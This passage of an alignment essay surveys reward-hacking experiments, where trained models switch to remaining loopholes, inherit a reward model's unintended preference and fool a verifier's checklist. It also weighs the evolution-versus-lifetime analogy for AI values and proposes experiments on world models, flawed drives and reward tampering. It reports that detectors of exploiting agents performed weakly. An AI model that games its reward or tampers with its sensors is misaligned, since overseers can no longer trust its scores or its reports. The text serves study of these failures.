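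Beigi and colleagues tested what happens when the reward changes after an agent has learned to hack it. When they closed two of the three loopholes, the model switched to the third, using it in 49% to 61% of its answers within 60 steps. Switching to a correct reward cut hacking from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and eventually to 3%, but the model could still explain the loopholes as well as before. When the researchers restored the flawed reward after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

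The agent's knowledge did no visible harm while cheating brought no extra reward, which is encouraging for designers who can supply a correct reward and keep it in place. But the result suggests that a period of good training will not make a later flaw in the reward harmless.

Updating can also carry a flaw forward. According to MIRI, an OpenAI reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention these creatures, and OpenAI used their answers to train further models, several of which mentioned creatures excessively. Nobody had intended this preference, which closely resembled the hidden preferences of Arak and Enquist's simulated networks. It was easy to notice because goblins are rarely relevant to an answer.

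Even a good judge can miss subtler flaws. After training with the strong verifier, Mahmoud and colleagues asked leading models to compare the trained chatbot's answers with the original's. Models that used the checklist preferred the trained chatbot, but those without it preferred the original because the new answers, though they covered more points, were less accurate, less relevant and more long-winded. The verifier had applied the checklist fairly well, but the checklist gave too little weight to accuracy.

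## What would count as evidence, and how far animals stand in for machines

Unlike the human taste for sugar, the checklist that gave too little weight to accuracy was written by people, who can rewrite it. Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless treat that taste as a warning about AI, while their critics find reassurance in other human traits, such as lasting affection for dogs. Whether either inference holds depends on which part of an animal's history corresponds to which part of a machine's.

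### Two ways to match animals with machines

Yudkowsky and Soares compare natural selection to AI training (*evolution-as-training*). Selection favoured genes that spread, yet it produced people who mostly don't care about spreading their genes. If the comparison holds, engineers who train an AI for one purpose will probably get one that cares about something else.

In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, Pope argues that a training run is more like a person's lifetime of learning than like evolution. Natural selection set people's drives and learning rules but did not directly set their values, which grew out of each person's experience. Byrnes also prefers this comparison, called *lifetime-as-training*.

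| In the animal | Evolution-as-training | Lifetime-as-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural selection | The training run | The engineers' search for a good design |
| Inborn drives | Part of the trained result | The reward function |
| A lifetime's learning | What the AI does after training | The training run |
| An adult's values | The trained result | The trained result |

Pope points out that training adjusts an AI's thinking directly, much as experience adjusts a brain, whereas natural selection can only adjust genes. There are also billions of people to study, all with somewhat different drives and upbringings, but the human species evolved only once. He roughly estimated that 60% of our evidence on how training shapes values should come from human learning and 4% from evolution. He later gave much more weight to machine learning experiments.

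Lifetime-as-training leads to a more hopeful forecast. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably won't want a future without them, however powerful that person becomes. Pope doesn't claim that people pursue whatever their drives reward. Most people would refuse to press a button that maximized their reward but killed a family member.

If we compare evolution to training, the human taste for ice cream shows a trained mind departing from its training. If we instead compare a person's lifetime to training, the eater gets exactly what the drive rewards, and the fault lies in the reward function. Pope objects in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that selection could not discourage people from eating ice cream before it existed, whereas developers can penalise a bad behaviour once they see it. Penalising the behaviour helps only if developers see it in time.

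### Could selection have done better?

Pope also argues that selection had almost no chance of making people care about genetic fitness. By a standard result in genetics, selection changes the average of an inherited trait in proportion to the covariance between that trait and fitness. No ancestral human had the concept of genetic fitness, so none could value it more than another did. Because this trait didn't vary, its covariance with fitness was zero and selection couldn't change it.

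A language model, by contrast, is trained on a great deal of text about what people want before anyone rewards it. This removes the obstacle that natural selection faced, though a model could still learn what people want without adopting it as a goal.

Selection also acts on an animal's behaviour as a whole, through how many descendants it leaves, and not separately on whether it predicts accurately or values the right things. An agent that plans with a world model keeps the two separate. It corrects its model against the facts, gets its reward from the designer, and uses both to work out a plan. Designers can therefore test each part, and the agent can apply its reward to situations it never met in training. But people have a similar separation within their own lives, as the bakery customer showed, so this difference weakens the comparison between training and evolution, but not the one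 between training and a lifetime.

### Weak evidence is still evidence

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) disputes the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead while its good behaviour fails to keep up. Pope thinks humans made such a leap because culture let each generation keep some of what the last one had learned. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning is passed on, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers don't throw away a lifetime's learning after each small design change, so he sees no reason to expect the same leap in AI.

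*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls Pope's account of the history misleading. Other animals also pass on some learning, as when young songbirds copy a tutor. Pope accepts that AIs could speed up sharply by doing AI research, but he considers that a different mechanism.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, offers a useful test in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. If humans had turned out to pursue genetic fitness deliberately, we would surely have found that encouraging, so the fact that they didn't must be at least slightly discouraging.

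Some invented numbers show how both could be partly right. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that trained minds usually end up with aims far from what they were trained for. If they do, humans had a 90% chance of being indifferent to fitness. If they don't, the chance was still 80%, because selection could hardly have done better. Observing that humans are indifferent then raises the initial 50% only to 53%. If we replace the 80% with 30%, it rises to 75%. Pope's argument about missing concepts is a good reason to prefer 80% to 30%, and so to treat evolution as weak evidence.

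Pope adds that modern people have learned in the modern environment since birth, so they are more like a second training run on different data than like ancestral people moved to a new environment. Mowshowitz replies that developers will also keep training new systems on new data, so Pope's point is hardly comforting if the results depend on the details.

Direct evidence from machines should eventually make the analogy with evolution unnecessary. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares relying on the analogy to estimating one war's casualties from the average of all wars when reports from that war are available. The essay still accepts that evolution shows a selection process *can* produce a mind whose goals differ from what it was selected for.

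### Contraception and falling birth rates

Contraception is the usual example of people defeating the purpose of a drive. People learned what causes conception and how to prevent it, while the desire for sex stayed the same. Yudkowsky says human behavior diverged from genetic fitness late in human history, when contraception and much other technology arrived in a burst.

Kaj Sotala disputes this in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. People limited the size of their families long before modern contraception, often by killing or neglecting infants. Among the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, parents disposed of about a fifth of their children. In a study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* adds that devices resembling condoms are at least 5,000 years old.

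Family size has also long followed the economic value of children. Foragers, who have to carry and feed their children for years, have fewer than farmers, who can put theirs to work. Sotala concludes that selection gave people several desires, including for sex and for children, and that people still weigh these much as they always did. In one 2022 survey, only 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted any.

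A commenter replied that the argument is only that the same drives now have different results, not that the drives have changed. Sotala accepted this but rejected the stronger claim that behaviour should become almost unrecognisable by the original standard. Infanticide among foragers doesn't settle the matter either. A forager mother who could carry only one small child may have raised more surviving children by having fewer, while a prosperous couple who stop at one child probably won't have more grandchildren as a result.

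Consider a couple who could raise four children but use contraception and have two, as they planned.

| Standard | Verdict on their use of contraception |
| --- | --- |
| Their own genetic fitness | Poor, since they have half the children they could have raised |
| The drives themselves | Mostly good, since they enjoy sex and care for their children |
| Their considered aims | Good, since they have the family they wanted |

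Some people apply a fourth standard, the success of the whole species. Cannell argues that human intelligence enormously increased our genetic success, and a comment on *Are humans misaligned with evolution* calls this the single correct measure. The world's population has grown roughly a thousandfold since farming began. But natural selection depends on how well individuals and their genes do relative to their rivals, so a growing population doesn't show that its members are doing the best they can for their own genes.

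The verdict on the species could also change with time. Many rich countries now have about 1.5 births per woman, below the roughly 2.1 needed to replace the population. If the whole world stayed at 1.5, each generation would be about 71% as large as the last, and undoing a thousandfold increase in population would take about 20 generations, or 600 years. Long before then, selection might favour people who want large families, if that desire is partly inherited.

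The couple's considered aims are a sensible standard for judging a human life, but they are the wrong standard for the comparison with machines, because the designer of an AI is in the position of natural selection. An AI that had escaped its designer's purpose might be as content with the result as the couple are.

Birth rates also fell for many reasons besides knowledge, including lower child mortality, better education for women and the rising cost of raising children. We cannot separate the effects of these causes using the historical record. Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. An experiment could supply such a theory.

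### An experiment that changes only the world model

The sweet-eating agent would make a good subject. Researchers could put it in a simulated orchard and record one large set of experiences, including some with a machine that boils down juice. They would train world models of six sizes on those recordings for the same number of updates, then freeze them. Every agent would have the same actions and compare the same number of plans. Since a larger network doesn't always predict better, the researchers would also measure how accurately each model predicts the results of the agent's actions, both one step and many steps ahead.

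They would then test every combination of the six models, three environments and three drives. The environments are an orchard with fruit only, one with the boiling machine, and one where the agent can also interfere with its taste sensor. The drives are the simple one, the capped one with a small penalty for effort, and the true benefit. Running each of the 54 combinations 20 times gives 1,080 runs. If agents do worse with better models even when their drive is the true benefit, something is wrong with the experiment.

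Testing every combination of knowledge and opportunity matters because harm may require both. With the simple drive, an agent without a machine gets a benefit of 4.8 from the best fruit, whether its model is good or bad. An agent with a machine it doesn't understand also gets 4.8. Only an agent that has the machine and understands it reaches a sweetness of 30 and a benefit of −15. Comparing that agent only with an ignorant one in a plain orchard would not show whether the knowledge, the machine or the combination caused the harm.

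Researchers should measure losses to a manipulator in separate trials that add a seller offering a sweet at 30. The table uses the earlier example and assumes that boiling juice requires nothing beyond the small effort already included in the capped drive. The seller charges an agent with the simple drive 21 coins and one with the capped drive 1.7.

| Drive | Can the agent boil juice? | Harm the agent does alone | Further loss to the seller |
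| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | No | 0 | 40.8 |
| Simple | Yes | 19.8 | 0 |
| Capped | No | 0 | 21.5 |
| Capped | Yes | −0.2 | 0 |

Under the simple drive, learning to boil juice makes the agent dangerous but ends the seller's power over it, because the agent can now make the sweet itself. A single total would hide the new danger because it would fall from 40.8 to 19.8. Under the capped drive, the skilled agent prefers its own juice at 10 to the seller's sweet, so knowledge reduces both the danger and the seller's power.

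Researchers should then run the whole experiment with two kinds of agent. One ranks plans by the score it expects from its drive, and the other by a learned value function, as Turner and Pope expect of real learners. In further runs, researchers could train the models for longer or let the agents consider more plans, to measure each effect separately.

### The curve each view predicts

Let d be the chance that an agent finds a harmful trigger, f the chance that it then foresees the harm and refuses, and L the loss if it doesn't refuse. The expected harm is

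H = L × d × (1 − f).

A better world model can raise both d and f. The figures below are invented.

| World model | d | f | Harm, as a share of L | Harm if foresight never leads to refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 0.10 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Medium | 0.60 | 0.10 | 54% | 60% |
| Large | 0.95 | 0.80 | 19% | 95% |

Byrnes's warning about flawed rewards implies steady worsening, as in the last column, at least for agents that keep adjusting their desires to fit the reward. The reward-tampering theorists should instead expect a threshold, as with Ring and Orseau's delusion box.

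Turner and Pope should expect harm to rise and then fall as agents that plan by learned values become more capable, since only the more capable ones could foresee what a trigger like the litter robot's button would do to them. LeCun should expect no increase in harm if engineers have chosen the cost functions well. Most pessimists would also expect no increase if the drive were perfect, so only runs with a flawed drive can distinguish the views.

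If an experiment stopped at the medium model, researchers could not distinguish growing danger from a temporary rise. They would also need to report every run, because the average will climb smoothly even if each agent switches suddenly, as long as the agents switch at different levels of ability.

### Results that should change minds

The claim that fixed drives do more harm as world models improve would lose support if harm did not increase with better models, even when the drive was flawed and unbounded and a harmful trigger was within reach. Researchers would have to confirm that the agents with better models could predict the trigger's effects, because otherwise the agents might have left it alone only because they didn't know what it did.

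Turner and Pope's view would be less plausible if agents that planned by learned values kept seeking the trigger after they could predict how it would change them. LeCun's would be less plausible if engineers repeatedly tested a cost module on weak agents, found no fault, and then saw strong agents do harm when using it. To test Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about unpredictability, researchers could ask forecasters before each run to predict what the largest agent will do. Accurate forecasts would count against the claim.

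A single striking story is not evidence for either side. People remember the beetle on the beer bottle and the boat that went in circles because they are odd, but such stories don't show how many animals or programs behaved sensibly. If one agent in 1,000 goes wrong at every level of ability, but people watch ten times as many advanced agents as simple ones, they will collect ten times as many stories about the advanced ones. Comparisons between successive commercial models don't favour either side either, because the models' training also differs.

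### The nearest attempts so far

Several published experiments vary part of what this test requires.

| Experiment | What it varied | What it left uncontrolled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pan and colleagues | Network size, training time, fineness of control and quality of observations | No learned world model, and no crossing of these factors |
| Sorg and colleagues | How far ahead a bird planned | They chose a new reward at each depth |
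| Gao and colleagues | Language model size and breadth of search | Only two model sizes, which also differed in writing ability |
| Ha and Schmidhuber | Randomness of the learned predictions | The reward had no deliberate flaw |
| Beigi and colleagues | Model size, and use of knowledge about loopholes | Larger models were also better programmers |

Pan and colleagues came closest to separating the effects of different kinds of ability. When they let a traffic agent control its acceleration more finely without enlarging its network, its reward stayed about the same but its true score fell, so more precise control can do harm by itself. In their main comparison, however, they always enlarged the network that chose actions together with the one that estimated future reward, so we cannot tell from the results which mattered.

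They also found that the flawed reward and the true score usually rose and fell together from one trial to the next, even in agents that had learned to exploit the flaw, so a designer who checked only that correlation would have missed the problem. The team tried to detect bad behaviour by comparing each agent with a smaller, trusted one, but every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

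### Matching tests in animals and people

Rats can learn the layout of a maze by exploring it without any food, so researchers can change what rats know without changing their drives. Half the rats could explore one maze for a week while the others explored a different one. All of them would then enter the first maze, with very sweet, low-protein food in one arm and balanced food in the others. If the rats that already knew the maze ate more of the sweet food and grew less well than the others, knowledge would have made their drive more dangerous. To measure exploitability, the experimenters could make rats give up balanced food to reach the sweet arm, and compare how much each group gave up.

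This would test an animal's knowledge of where things are, but not whether it can foresee what a food will do to its health or desires. Turner and Barrett rely on that kind of foresight, and testing it requires human subjects.

The semaglutide trial varied people's appetite but not their knowledge. A trial with four groups could vary both. One group would get the drug, one a thorough course on nutrition and how companies design food, one both, and one a placebo with an unrelated course. If the course worked much better alongside the drug, that would suggest people can use what they know only when the drive is weak enough. Researchers would also need to ask volunteers beforehand how much they cared about their health.

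The analogy between animals and machines could be tested in the same way. Before running the simulated orchard, researchers could use the results from rats and people to predict the shape of each curve. If those predictions were no more accurate than predictions based only on earlier machine experiments, animals would be a poor guide to machines on this question.
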